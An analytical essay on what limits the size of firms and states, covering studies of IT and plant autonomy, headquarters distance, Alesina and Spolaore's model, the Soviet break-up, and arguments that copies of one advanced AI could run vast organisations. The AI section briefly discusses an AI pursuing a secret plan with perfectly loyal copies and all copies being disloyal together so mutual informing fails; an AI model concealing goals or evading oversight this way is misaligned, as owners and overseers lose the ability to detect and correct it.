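Firms choose their own technology, however, so Bloom and colleagues looked for outside influences on the choice. For ERP, they used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the small German town where SAP, the leading ERP seller, has its headquarters. A continental European firm twice as far from Walldorf as another was around 24 percent less likely to have ERP. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of leased data lines. Both methods gave results in the expected direction. In one version, though, the estimated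 effect of ERP was about nine times as large as in the simple comparison, and that of intranets about sixteen times as large. These estimates are too large to take literally. Bloom and colleagues would have liked distance and line prices to have a stronger influence on the choice of technology.

The effects in the simple comparison are small. Bloom and colleagues calculated what would happen if each technology became 60 percent more common. More ERP would raise plant managers' freedom by 0.038 of a standard deviation, and more intranets would lower it by 0.040. A firm that bought both, as many did, might therefore see little change in who made the decisions. More design and manufacturing software would widen the plant manager's span by only 0.4 percent, from seven to 7.03 for example, partly because few plants used it to begin with.

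Artificial intelligence can either centralise or decentralise decisions. An assistant that answers a mechanic's question at the machine should have the same effect as the design software, while a system that analyses every plant's reports for the chief executive should have the same effect as an intranet. The prediction that AI will centralise decisions therefore depends on firms using it mainly in the second way.

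### Headquarters at a distance

Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, found that the time a manager took to fly to a factory still mattered, so telephones and networks had not removed the cost of distance inside firms. He used American census records of factories from 1977 to 2005 and government records of every domestic flight. Whenever an airline opened a route that shortened the trip between a factory and its headquarters, he compared that factory with others whose trip had not changed.

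In 1985, for example, a manager flying from Boston to a plant in Memphis had to change planes in Atlanta. The next year Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began direct flights. Altogether, 10,533 plants gained a faster route, and the average one-way trip fell by 1 hour and 43 minutes, or a quarter.

Investment at these plants rose by 8 to 9 percent, or a little over $200,000 a year in 1997 dollars, and their productivity rose by 1.3 to 1.4 percent. The effect was significant only where the new route saved at least two hours on a round trip. Where the route saved more than two hours each way, investment rose by 15 percent.

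An airline might open a route because a city is booming, in which case factories there would have grown anyway. Giroud therefore controlled for changes at other plants in the same area and at other plants of the same firm. Neither investment nor productivity changed before the route opened. Investment rose six to twelve months afterward, and productivity twelve to eighteen months afterward. The results held for routes that came from a new hub or an airline merger, which no single factory is likely to have caused. They also held where only a distant leg of the journey had changed, such as Boston to Memphis on a trip to Little Rock.

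All these firms had telephones, so their managers must have learned or done something in person that they could not by phone. The effect was larger in the earlier years, before e-mail and video calls, and larger where people at headquarters were short of time. Better communication therefore seems to replace some visits. Plants and branches in France and Germany also grew after faster transport cut the travel time to headquarters.

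*Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* finds that part of the favoured plant's gain came from money and workers that headquarters took from other plants, especially ones that were less productive, outside the firm's main business or far away. This did not happen in firms that could easily raise money. Where it did, the productivity of the whole firm still rose, so headquarters was probably moving resources to better uses. Because of these transfers, the 8 to 9 percent overstates how much total investment grew.

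A productivity gain of 1.3 percent is also small compared with the 10 percent lost at every layer in Williamson's example. The two figures measure different things, since a shorter flight doesn't remove a layer. But if distance caused a large part of control loss in modern American manufacturing, a trip a quarter shorter should have raised productivity more.

Kalnins and Lafontaine (2013), in *Too Far Away?*, studied more than 1.7 million businesses in Texas and found that those farther from their owner's headquarters closed sooner. Hotels earned less per room after their owner's headquarters moved farther away or a more distant owner bought them. Kalnins and Lafontaine attribute this to poor monitoring and knowledge of local conditions.

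In the appendix, Kalnins and Lafontaine separate businesses with headquarters on the same premises from the rest. If their figures are hazard ratios, as is usual in this kind of analysis, a business ten miles from its headquarters was about 37 percent more likely to close in a given period than one on the same site, and a business a thousand miles away was about 64 percent more likely. More than half of the extra risk therefore arose in the first ten miles from headquarters, whereas Wohlstetter found that supply costs were concentrated near the fighting. However, an owner on the premises may simply care more, especially if the shop is his whole livelihood.

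Duchin and Sosyura, in *Remotely Productive*, found that companies performed worse when the chief executive lived far from headquarters, particularly when he lived several time zones away. Poor performance could also lead to distance, because a struggling company might have to accept a chief who refuses to move. To account for this, they used the disruption a move would cause the executive's spouse as an outside reason for living elsewhere, and the result held. They link the poor performance to lost information, short-term thinking and leisure, including boats and beach homes. Only the lost information is a problem of communication, so a better video link would not stop an executive from choosing leisure over work.

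Firms have nevertheless spread out as communication became cheaper. In Denmark, the average distance between firms' establishments and their headquarters has roughly doubled over recent decades. The firms concentrated managers at headquarters and moved production jobs elsewhere, and the number of managers for each production or clerical worker rose by 80 percent. Some of that increase came from machines replacing clerks and factory workers. But cheaper communication clearly did not let these firms run their more scattered operations with fewer managers per worker.

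## Disagreement in larger populations and the break-up of the Soviet Union

A government has to deal with whoever already lives in its territory, including people who want different laws, whereas a company can hire people who accept its plans, and employees who dislike the plans can resign. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modelled the disadvantages of preference heterogeneity, the extent to which people want different things from government, against the savings from spreading a government's expenses over more taxpayers.

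### The efficient number of countries

Suppose the world's people live evenly spread along a line of length 1, and that people who live farther apart also want more different things. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, call this an extreme assumption, but it keeps the model to one dimension. Each country is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle. A government is worth g to someone whose wishes it matches exactly, and it loses a fraction a of that value, or ga, for each unit of distance between them. Each government also costs k to run, however many people it serves, and its citizens share the bill equally.

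In a country of size s, the average person is s/4 from the middle, so

average cost per person = ga × s/4 + k/s

A larger country raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at s = √(4k/(ga)). The line has length 1, so the number of countries is 1/s:

efficient number = √(ga/(4k))

With ga = 32 and k = 0.5, this gives four countries.

Voters would choose more. Suppose they vote on adding a country, which makes each of the others slightly smaller. The average distance to a government falls by a quarter of the reduction in size. But half the people in every country find that their own distance falls by at least half of the reduction, while others end up farther away. The voter in the middle therefore compares the extra tax with a gain of ga/2 per unit of size, instead of ga/4, and the number that voting sustains is

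number under voting = √(ga/(2k))

In the example this is about 5.7, so five or six in practice.

| Number of countries | Average distance cost | Tax | Average total | Total for a person on a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

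The waste from voting is small here. Moving from four countries to 5.7 raises the average cost by only 6 percent.

Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, explains the excess with three regions of equal size. To put numbers on his example, suppose each person pays 9 for government if their region is independent and 3 if all three regions share one. A union saves everyone 6, but it adopts the policy that the middle region wants, which people in the two outer regions dislike as much as losing 7 each. They are each worse off by 1 in the union and vote to leave, although each person in the middle region then pays 6 more.

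The middle region could pay the others to stay and still be better off. Spolaore thinks such payments are rare because governments can't easily measure how much a region dislikes their policies, and because a region may fear that the money will stop once it has given up its chance to leave. After separatist violence in the German-speaking province of Bolzano in the 1960s, Italy dealt with the second problem by signing a treaty with Austria in 1971. The treaty promised the province more autonomy and referred disputes to the International Court of Justice.

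The total cost of disagreement within a country in this model is ga × s²/4, so the cost exponent b is 2. The exponent was 1.5 for moving force across Boulding's flat disc and about 1.06 for delegation in Williamson's firm. If the model is right, disagreement eventually becomes the largest of these costs as a country grows. But b is 2 only because each new citizen in the model wants something further from what the government offers than the existing citizens do.

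### Rulers who need few supporters

A ruler who keeps whatever tax is left after paying for the government wants a different size of country. Alesina and Spolaore assume that he has to give a minimum standard of living to a fraction δ of his people, or they will overthrow him. The cheapest people to satisfy live nearest the capital, and the farthest of these is δs/2 away. Everyone pays the same tax, so he sets it as high as that person will bear. Each citizen then earns him a fixed amount, minus ga × δs/2, minus k/s. He does best when

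number under rulers = √(gaδ/(2k))

With the same values as before, a ruler who needs half the people wants four countries, which is the efficient number. One who needs an eighth wants two. One who needs 1 person in 32, or about 3 percent, wants a single state for the whole world. He ignores the welfare of the people he doesn't need, even though they may be miserable.

David Friedman objected in a review for the Independent Institute that wanting more subjects does not give a ruler more subjects, since other rulers want the same territory. Alesina and Spolaore avoid this problem by assuming that borders end up where they suit the rulers as a group. *The Size and Number of Nations* (2013), a set of lecture slides, gives the intermarried royal families of Europe as an example of rulers who might have colluded in this way. Friedman's objection is a good one for a world of many rulers, but it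 matters less for a singleton, which has no rivals left.

A ruler can also try to reduce disagreement by changing what people want. Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2013) argue in *Nation-Building and Education* that nations stay together when citizens share enough values and can talk to one another. Spolaore observes that the Ottoman sultans, who needed little consent, tolerated very different minorities. Governments that had to listen to their people were more likely to try to make them alike, through schools, propaganda or force.

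### Who left the Soviet Union

The 1989 census counted about 287 million people in the Soviet Union's 15 republics. Russians made up 51 percent, Ukrainians 15 percent and Uzbeks 6 percent. The rest belonged to more than a hundred smaller nationalities. About four fifths of the population spoke Russian well, and many had learned it at school.

For decades the Communist Party needed the support of only a small part of this population. After the Second World War the Party fought guerrillas in Lithuania for about eight years and deported more than 100,000 Lithuanians. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, allowed a freer press and then, in 1989 and 1990, competitive elections. In the model's terms, these reforms raised δ, and Alesina and Spolaore predict that democratisation leads to secession.

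| Republic | Share of Soviet population | Its own nationality, as a share of its people | Vote to keep a reformed union, March 1991 | Declared independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 1.3% | 80% | boycotted | March 1990 |
| Georgia | 1.9% | 70% | boycotted | April 1991 |
| Estonia | 0.5% | 62% | boycotted | August 1991 |
| Latvia | 0.9% | 52% | boycotted | August 1991 |
| Ukraine | 18% | 73% | about 70% in favour | August 1991 |
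| Uzbekistan | 7% | 71% | about 94% in favour | August 1991 |
| Kazakhstan | 6% | 40% | about 94% in favour | December 1991 |
| Russia | 51% | 82% | about 71% in favour | never; agreed to dissolve the union in December 1991 |

Estonia and Latvia announced in the spring of 1990 that they were moving towards independence. The three Baltic republics fit the model well. They had been independent until Stalin annexed them in 1940, they used the Latin alphabet, and most of their believers were Catholic or Lutheran.

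Central Asia fits this pattern badly. Uzbeks and Kazakhs differed from Russians in language and religion at least as much as Estonians did, yet their republics were among the last to leave. Money may explain this, since the Baltic republics were the richest in the union, while Central Asia was poor and received large transfers from the central budget. Spolaore notes that poorer regions gain from sharing a treasury with richer ones, and richer regions lose. But Georgia and Moldova were not rich, and they boycotted the vote too. The party also still controlled politics in most of Central Asia, so the 94 percent vote there for keeping the union may be weak evidence of what people wanted.

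The three Baltic republics, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova boycotted the referendum. These six republics had about 21 million people, or 7 percent of the Soviet population. A model in which people at the edges are discontented can explain why Moscow lost them, but it less easily explains why the republics with the other 93 percent of the population also split up.

### Could Moscow have held the republics?

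In Kosovo, NATO had one soldier for every 40 inhabitants. At that ratio, Moscow would have needed about 520,000 soldiers to hold the six republics, out of armed forces of three to four million. Holding all 14 non-Russian republics would have required about 3.5 million, roughly the entire armed forces, and many of the conscripts came from those republics.

Kosovo may understate the number of soldiers needed, because most of its people welcomed NATO. When Russia invaded Chechnya for the second time in 1999, it used roughly 90,000 soldiers against a population of about a million. At that ratio, one soldier for every 11 people, the six republics would have required 1.9 million soldiers. Moscow could probably have held them for some years, with terrible losses, but it could not have occupied the whole union against the will of its people.

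Moscow made little use of force to hold the union together. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, and then stopped. The next month about 90 percent of those who voted in Lithuania supported independence. In August, party and army hardliners seized power in Moscow to save the union, but their troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. The unwillingness to kill large numbers of people therefore extended well beyond Gorbachev. China's rulers were willing to do so in Beijing in 1989, and they stayed in power. Without this restraint in Moscow, the Soviet Union would probably have lasted longer, however much its peoples disagreed.

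Economic failure also made the union less worth keeping. The price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986, and by 1990 output was falling and many shops were empty. This helps to explain the shift in Ukraine, where about 70 percent voted for a reformed union in March 1991 and more than 90 percent voted for independence in December. The shift was smaller than it looks, because Ukrainians had also voted in March for much more self-government. Their language and religion had not changed in those nine months, but shortages had worsened, the coup had frightened people, and the central government had nearly stopped working. Economic hardship alone does not explain the break-up, since the Soviet Union had been through famines in the 1930s and 1940s without losing a republic. Elections now gave people who were angry about poverty a way to act.

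The end of the Cold War may have contributed too. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, argue that countries should break up when international conflict becomes less likely, because people then have less use for a large shared army. Spolaore's three regions can illustrate this. If the two outer regions fight the middle one over leaving, he calculates that their chance of success is

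chance of break-up = (h/f − 2/3)/(h/f − 1/3)

where h is what an unwelcome policy costs each person in the outer regions and f is what a government costs each person if a region pays alone. With h = 7 and f = 9, the chance is 25 percent. If peace abroad makes defence cheaper and f falls to 7, it rises to 50 percent. The timing fits the Soviet case, since relations with the United States improved greatly between 1985 and 1990. For Lithuanians, though, the army they feared most was already in Lithuania.

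Russia's exit is the hardest thing to explain with the model. In the model, the middle region always gains from a union, because it gets the policy it wants and others help to pay for it. Russia had the capital, half the people and the dominant language, but it also supplied oil and gas to the other republics at far below world prices. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians elected as their president in June 1991, was also competing with Gorbachev, the union's president, for control of the same taxes, ministries and army. On 8 December, Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement to dissolve the union, which would also end Gorbachev's presidency.

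Disagreement explains fairly well which republics wanted to leave first, and why they left once Moscow had to win votes to keep them. The army's restraint and the contest between Gorbachev and Yeltsin better explain why so little of the union remained by the end of 1991.

### Do more people disagree more?

Population alone is a poor guide to how much people disagree. South Korea has over 50 million people, nearly all of whom speak the same language, while Papua New Guinea has roughly a fifth as many people and more than 800 languages.

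The exponent for disagreement, b, depends on how a country grows. If its population doubles because families have more children, and the children hold the same mixture of views as their parents, the average distance from the government stays the same, so the total cost of disagreement doubles and b is 1. If the country doubles by annexing a neighbour with different views, the average distance rises, as it does on Alesina and Spolaore's line, and b is 2. So b should be high for conquerors and close to 1 for countries that grow within fixed borders.

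The economist Andrew Rose, in *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, looked for effects of population size in data on 200 countries over forty years. The outcomes he studied included income, inflation, health, education, the quality of institutions and heterogeneity. Small countries traded more with the rest of the world, but Rose found no other systematic difference between small and large countries.

Spolaore defends the model against this evidence by arguing that disagreement affects where borders are drawn. People in places with a lot of disagreement may have formed small countries to escape it. He compares countries to houses before modern heating. Large houses were harder to heat, so people in cold places built small ones. A survey might therefore find that the small houses were no warmer than the large ones, even though adding a room would have made any of them colder.

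The reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because the model then fits whether or not size and diversity are correlated. Better evidence comes from borders that the local people did not choose. Spolaore cites Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, who found that African ethnic groups split by colonial borders suffered longer and more destructive civil wars. He also cites Desmet and colleagues, who found that genetic, linguistic and cultural distances help to explain when and how the republics left Yugoslavia. Both results support the narrower claim that putting people who want different things under the wrong government is harmful, but neither shows that a larger population causes more disagreement.

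The benefits of size have also changed. Alesina and colleagues show that a large home market matters less to a country that can trade freely. Estonia could give up the Soviet market more easily because it could hope to sell to Finland and Sweden.

### Federalism as a remedy

Federalism lets regions decide the matters on which they disagree and leaves the centre the matters where sharing saves the most, such as defence. If regional governments decided the matters that cause three quarters of the disagreement in the first example, ga would fall from 32 to 8 and the efficient number of unions would fall from four to two. Regional governments also cost money, which reduces the gain. A union would still have to choose a single foreign policy, even if AI one day helped it tailor other policies to individuals.

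India gives some reason to think that concessions can reduce demands for secession. It redrew its states along language lines starting in 1956, and in 1963 the main Tamil party dropped its demand for independence. But India had just banned candidates from campaigning for secession, so the concessions may not be the only reason.

Federalism can also help a region to leave. Spolaore reports the view that it greatly eased the break-ups of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. Each Soviet republic had a parliament, ministries, a border and, on paper, the right to secede, but the Communist Party made the important decisions until the late 1980s. When the party lost control, each republic already had most of what it needed to become a state.

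All 15 Soviet republics became independent countries. Chechnya had at least as much reason to leave as most of them, since Stalin had deported the entire Chechen population in 1944. But it was a region within the Russian republic, and Russia fought two wars to keep it, so in this case administrative status mattered more than what people wanted.

In Spolaore's model of federalism, giving regions a little more power can make them more likely to secede, and only a high level of self-government reliably makes secession less likely. The Soviet republics had the institutions of self-government but little actual power, which may have been the worst combination for holding the union together.

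Power seems to be less concentrated in more populous countries. Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, found this pattern when they compared most sovereign states since the nineteenth century. They attribute it to heterogeneity and a lack of trust. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Concentration*, a chapter of a book on the effects of population, also argue that power is more fragmented in larger countries.

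Gerring, Jaeger and Maguire (2016) had stated the reverse in the abstract of a working paper with almost the same title, writing that populous polities have more concentrated authority and giving efficiency as one of the reasons. Their later publications are the better guide to their current view, but the reversal is a reason not to treat the finding as a law of politics. The link between large populations and shared power may also exist partly because large countries that refused to share power were more likely to fall apart. China, with 1.4 billion people and one ruling party, shows that the link is at most a tendency.

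### When diversity protects the ruler

In 1787 opponents of the proposed American constitution thought a republic so large and mixed was absurd. James Madison answered them in the tenth of the *Federalist Papers*, essays supporting the constitution. He agreed that a larger republic would contain more interests, but thought this would make it safer, because no single interest was likely to form a majority. Even if a majority wanted to oppress everyone else, its members would struggle to find one another and act together.

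The division into many groups that Madison thought would protect minorities can also protect a dictator. Suppose a revolt succeeds only if 30 percent of the people join it. One group of 40 percent can overthrow the ruler by itself. If the same people are split into ten groups of 4 percent, at least eight groups have to join, and the ruler can stop the revolt by buying off three. The local marriages of China's elite families protected later emperors in the same way.

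A ruler may keep the state weak to keep the opposition divided. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2016), in *The Political Agenda Effect and State Centralization*, argue that a centralised state encourages citizens from different regions and ethnic groups to demand the same public goods instead of favours for their own group, which makes their demands more effective. Cheap communication can have a similar effect, as the telegraph did in British India.

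Diversity helps a ruler mainly when his opponents want to replace him, because they have to agree on who will rule next and what the new government will do. Groups that want to leave need to agree only on leaving. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians speak different languages, but in August 1989 as many as two million of them formed a human chain across their republics because they all wanted to leave the Soviet Union.

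A group can secede most easily if it lives in one place and already has its own parliament or officials. Such groups make a state harder to rule, particularly if the centre insists on one law for everyone. If the groups live mixed together, none of them can secede with its own territory, and each may fear its neighbours more than the ruler. From 1988 Armenians and Azerbaijanis fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan. The conflict kept them from acting together against Moscow, but Moscow had to send troops to contain it, and both Armenia and Azerbaijan eventually left the Soviet Union.

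## The argument that advanced AI removes the costs of size

Moscow lost its republics partly because their people wanted different things, and the Qing emperor lost revenue because his officials wanted money for themselves. Several writers argue that an organisation staffed by copies of one advanced AI would avoid both problems among its members, so it could grow far larger than any human company or government. Such systems do not exist yet, so most of the argument is reasoning about what they would be like.

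### Copies that want the same thing

Bostrom made the argument briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014). Large human organisations lose some of the advantages of scale to bureaucracy and disloyalty, including leaked secrets, but an AI system could avoid a sizeable part of these losses because its modules need not have preferences of their own. He added that perfectly loyal parts would help an AI pursue a secret plan for years, because a rival would have no disgruntled employees to bribe.

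Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer, went further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do practically any mental work a person can. Wei Dai thought companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, which means a cost exponent b above 1. He argued that if every worker were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all the costs that come from differing values, such as audits and haggling over private information, would disappear. Looking only at efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy, and he expected some countries to try this.

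He did not measure the exponent. In Williamson's firm it was only about 1.06, and in Garicano's it was close to 1. An exponent slightly above 1 may still stop real firms from growing, since their economies of scale are often modest too.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of the AI could replace all 30,000 middle managers, check every change to the software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that such firms will work roughly this way, though he writes with great confidence.

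### What has to be true

The argument combines four premises, and any of them could fail while the others held.

| Premise | Cost it would lower | What it assumes about future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copies share their aims | theft, shirking and flattery in delegation | copies keep the same aims after they specialise |
| Skill is cheap to copy | training managers, and questions passed up to them | one system can do a top manager's whole job |
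| Communication loses nothing | honest mistakes in passing on orders and reports | copies can read one another's internal states exactly |
| The centre's attention grows with computing power | waiting for the centre to decide | more computing keeps producing better decisions |

The premise about skill is already partly true, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly and cheaply, although each running copy uses computing power. The rest of that premise and the other premises are assumptions.

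The argument depends mostly on the AI copies having the same aims. Two copies that start out identical may still fight over a budget, as human managers do, if one has to raise sales and the other has to cut costs. When the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Wei Dai's post for his newsletter, he pointed out that the argument does not seem to hold if the economy runs on many separate AI services, each built for one task, and Wei Dai agreed.

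Identical aims also change the risk to the owner. Suppose each of 1,000 human managers has a 1 percent chance of being seriously disloyal, independently of the others. The owner should expect about ten disloyal managers and 990 who might report them. If the managers are copies of one AI that has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the expected number is still ten, but either none or all 1,000 will be disloyal. The Spanish crown's method of letting officials inform on one another would not work on the copies. Patel concedes in a footnote that the principal-agent problem between the AI chief and the shareholders would get worse, because the chief would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing.

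Patel expects copies to exchange latent representations, the arrays of numbers inside a model, instead of words. In another footnote he wonders whether they should keep using something like words, because compressing a thought helps turn it into an insight. Shah raised a related difficulty from his time at large companies. He wanted the same things as his employer, but the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily, so sending him the whole plan without errors would not have helped much.

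Central attention would still cost money. Patel suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, or $500,000 for each current employee. If this spending grew in proportion to the firm, b for central attention would be 1. That would be a great improvement on the situation of Philip II, whose attention did not grow with his empire.

Loyal copies could also reduce the harm from slow messages. A copy of the British cabinet stationed in Cape Town in 1878 would not have sent Cetshwayo an ultimatum, because it would not have wanted the war. It would have needed the mail only to learn what had changed in London.

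None of the premises makes soldiers or fuel cheaper to move, or makes the people being governed agree with one another. Better information also does not make a ruler kinder. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so miscalculation did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s.

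### Hayek and the person on the spot

Wei Dai and Patel are mainly concerned with what the members of an organisation want, whereas the best-known argument against central control, Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), concerns what they know. Economists such as Oskar Lange had proposed that a planning board could set prices and correct them by trial and error. Hayek replied that nobody has all the knowledge the board would need. Much of it is local knowledge, such as which vehicle will travel half empty tomorrow, and the people who have it often cannot write it down. He concluded that they should make the decisions themselves and learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else.

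Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could reverse this conclusion. Their starting point, as Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's workshop slides put it, is that an organisation should keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek did this by moving the decisions to the knowledge. If AI can move the knowledge instead, headquarters can decide. (The slides list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.)

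### Headquarters and two cafés

In the model, a headquarters and two café managers choose who will own the cafés. Each makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then they bargain over the income. Ownership matters because it determines what each could earn if the bargaining failed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income using the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what it adds when they arrive in a random order. Half the time, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone. One time in six, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. The remaining third of the time, she arrives last, with headquarters already there, and what she adds doesn't depend on who owns what.

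Let v be what an extra hour of her effort adds when she and headquarters run her café together. The coordination gain λ is the number by which v is multiplied when headquarters directs both cafés. Local autonomy α is the fraction of v she could earn alone in a café of her own. Leaving out the part that is the same either way, the extra hour brings her

λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

v/6 + αv/2 if she owns hers

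Central ownership gives her more reason to work when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. Central ownership can be better even when the condition fails, if headquarters' investment matters enough.

Suppose v is £60, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.8. Then λ is above the threshold of 1.6, so central ownership is better, and the manager's extra hour brings her £18 instead of £16.

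Suppose, with Hayek, that no manager can pass her knowledge on to anyone else. Headquarters and one manager then cannot use the other café, because neither knows how to run it. The coordination gain disappears, and under central ownership her hour brings her only £10. Headquarters gains nothing from owning ovens it cannot use without her, so local ownership is better however large λ is. If AI then copies the managers' knowledge to headquarters, the £18 returns and central ownership is better again.

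Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* observes that a franchise's manual already covers many local decisions, while headquarters has the hard-won skills in marketing and supply. An AI that gave a café owner those skills would raise α. If α rose to 0.5, the threshold would be 2.5.

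| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own them |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge cannot move | £10 | £16 |
| AI moves it to headquarters | £18 | £16 |
| AI also raises local autonomy to 0.5 | £18 | £25 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect central ownership to win where coordination matters a lot. The model cannot settle the question, because λ and α can take any value and nobody has measured how AI changes either.

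The model also leaves out much of what worried Hayek. In each version the parties eventually reach a deal and use both cafés together, so ownership affects only how hard they try. The model doesn't cover whether headquarters would make good decisions with the knowledge it receives. And if AI replaces the café managers, their motivation no longer matters.

### How much the centre can handle

Human headquarters can look at only so much, whatever they own. In a larger version of the model there are N cafés, and headquarters can attend to K of them in each round of decisions. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better when

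λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With the earlier values of λ and α, headquarters has to handle at least 67 when the chain has 100 cafés and at least 667 when it has 1,000. A human office that can manage only 67 would have far too little capacity for the larger chain, whereas an AI could add computing power as the chain grew.

This result depends on how the model counts work. Each café takes up one unit of attention, and coordination multiplies its value by the same λ no matter how many cafés the chain has. If headquarters instead had to consider how every café affected every other, a chain ten times as large would take about a hundred times as much work, so b would be close to 2. More computing power would then put off the limit without removing it.

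### Cookies, Walmart and an AI shopkeeper

The evidence in the paper comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of the founders said a manager's job was to execute the plan, not make it. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop stocked. The four largest American retailers now have over 40 percent of the sector's sales, up from less than 15 percent in the 1970s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow, mostly in sales rather than staff.

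Mrs. Fields and Walmart show that a head office can take over decisions that once looked local. The sales figures are weaker evidence, because a chain can grow while giving its managers more freedom, and easy credit may have paid for much of the growth. Bloom and colleagues found that one kind of software increased plant managers' freedom while internal networks reduced it. All of this evidence comes from ordinary computers, not AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's closest example of AI in charge is an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop. The model made some absurdly bad decisions, and the shop made no profit.

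Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decentralisation may persist. They wrote in 2025 that people were still better than AI at reading faces and at handling rare cases, such as an unusual disease on a scan. Neither AIs nor people can write contracts that cover every eventuality, so distant AIs may need the right to act alone, especially where messages take too long. Laws may require a human pilot or judge, and people may want one even where the law doesn't require it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink as a share of the economy, though turbulent periods might favour local decisions for a while.

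### Knowledge that is out of date or does not exist yet

Much local knowledge is already in records that a computer can read. Walmart, for example, can learn from its checkout records which customers like peppermint ice cream. AI can also study what experts do and learn skills that they cannot explain.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes knowledge that is harder to record. A bank manager senses from a client's posture and the rhythm of his speech that something is wrong with his request for a loan extension. Whoever builds a system to replace her has to decide what to record, and may leave out those cues. But the philosopher Michael Polanyi once used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and some cars now drive themselves. The essay answers that people are more ambiguous than roads. That may be right, but it is more a reason to expect slow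 progress than proof that a machine can never acquire the manager's knowledge.

Change is a harder problem. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates two difficulties in Hayek's argument, collecting knowledge and reacting to it in time. Suppose a tenth of a report's still-accurate facts go out of date each day. A report that takes five days to reach headquarters is 59 percent accurate when it arrives, while one that takes a day is 90 percent accurate. But if AI also makes local businesses change their prices and products five times as fast, the one-day report is only 59 percent accurate too. Faster collection helps only if it speeds up more than the change does, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider.

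Some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. In 1979 Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, a co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, over the objections of the rest of the company. Cosmos Institute cites the Walkman as evidence against central planning, but Morita made the decision from the centre of Sony. A single giant firm could also run such experiments, but if its chief turned down an idea, nobody else would be free to try it.

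Simulations have not yet tested this point. The planner in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) receives only a noisy signal of demand, but the paper acknowledges that its competing systems do not yet face the same discovery problem. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites proofs that no efficient way of allocating goods can use less information than a competitive market, though this advantage matters less if AI makes information very easy to send.

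AI might even stop people from producing the knowledge that a centre wants to collect. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026) explains that people who study a problem of their own usually also learn something general, which adds to what everyone knows. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), sufficiently accurate AI advice can make people stop studying problems themselves, until general knowledge disappears. The model also gives some support to the centralisers, because better pooling of what people learn makes collapse less likely. However, it assumes that general knowledge comes from human effort, and AI that could do original research would weaken that assumption.

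### Who tells the planner it is wrong

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares a firm's internal planning with the market around it. Bankruptcy is a very poor way for firms to learn, because it is a single result of millions of decisions and does not show which of them were bad. Its advantage is that managers cannot talk their way out of it. Firms learn much faster from internal targets, but a firm can meet all of them and still be making something nobody wants.

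Researchers at DeepMind used both kinds of signal when they trained 30 AI agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned during a match. But an agent could earn many points while its team lost, so the researchers also replaced agents that did badly with altered copies of agents that did well.

Patel accepts that a firm needs this kind of outside check, and therefore doubts that one firm will inevitably take over the whole economy. Once a company has bought its last competitor, it can no longer tell from its sales whether customers would have preferred another firm's product.

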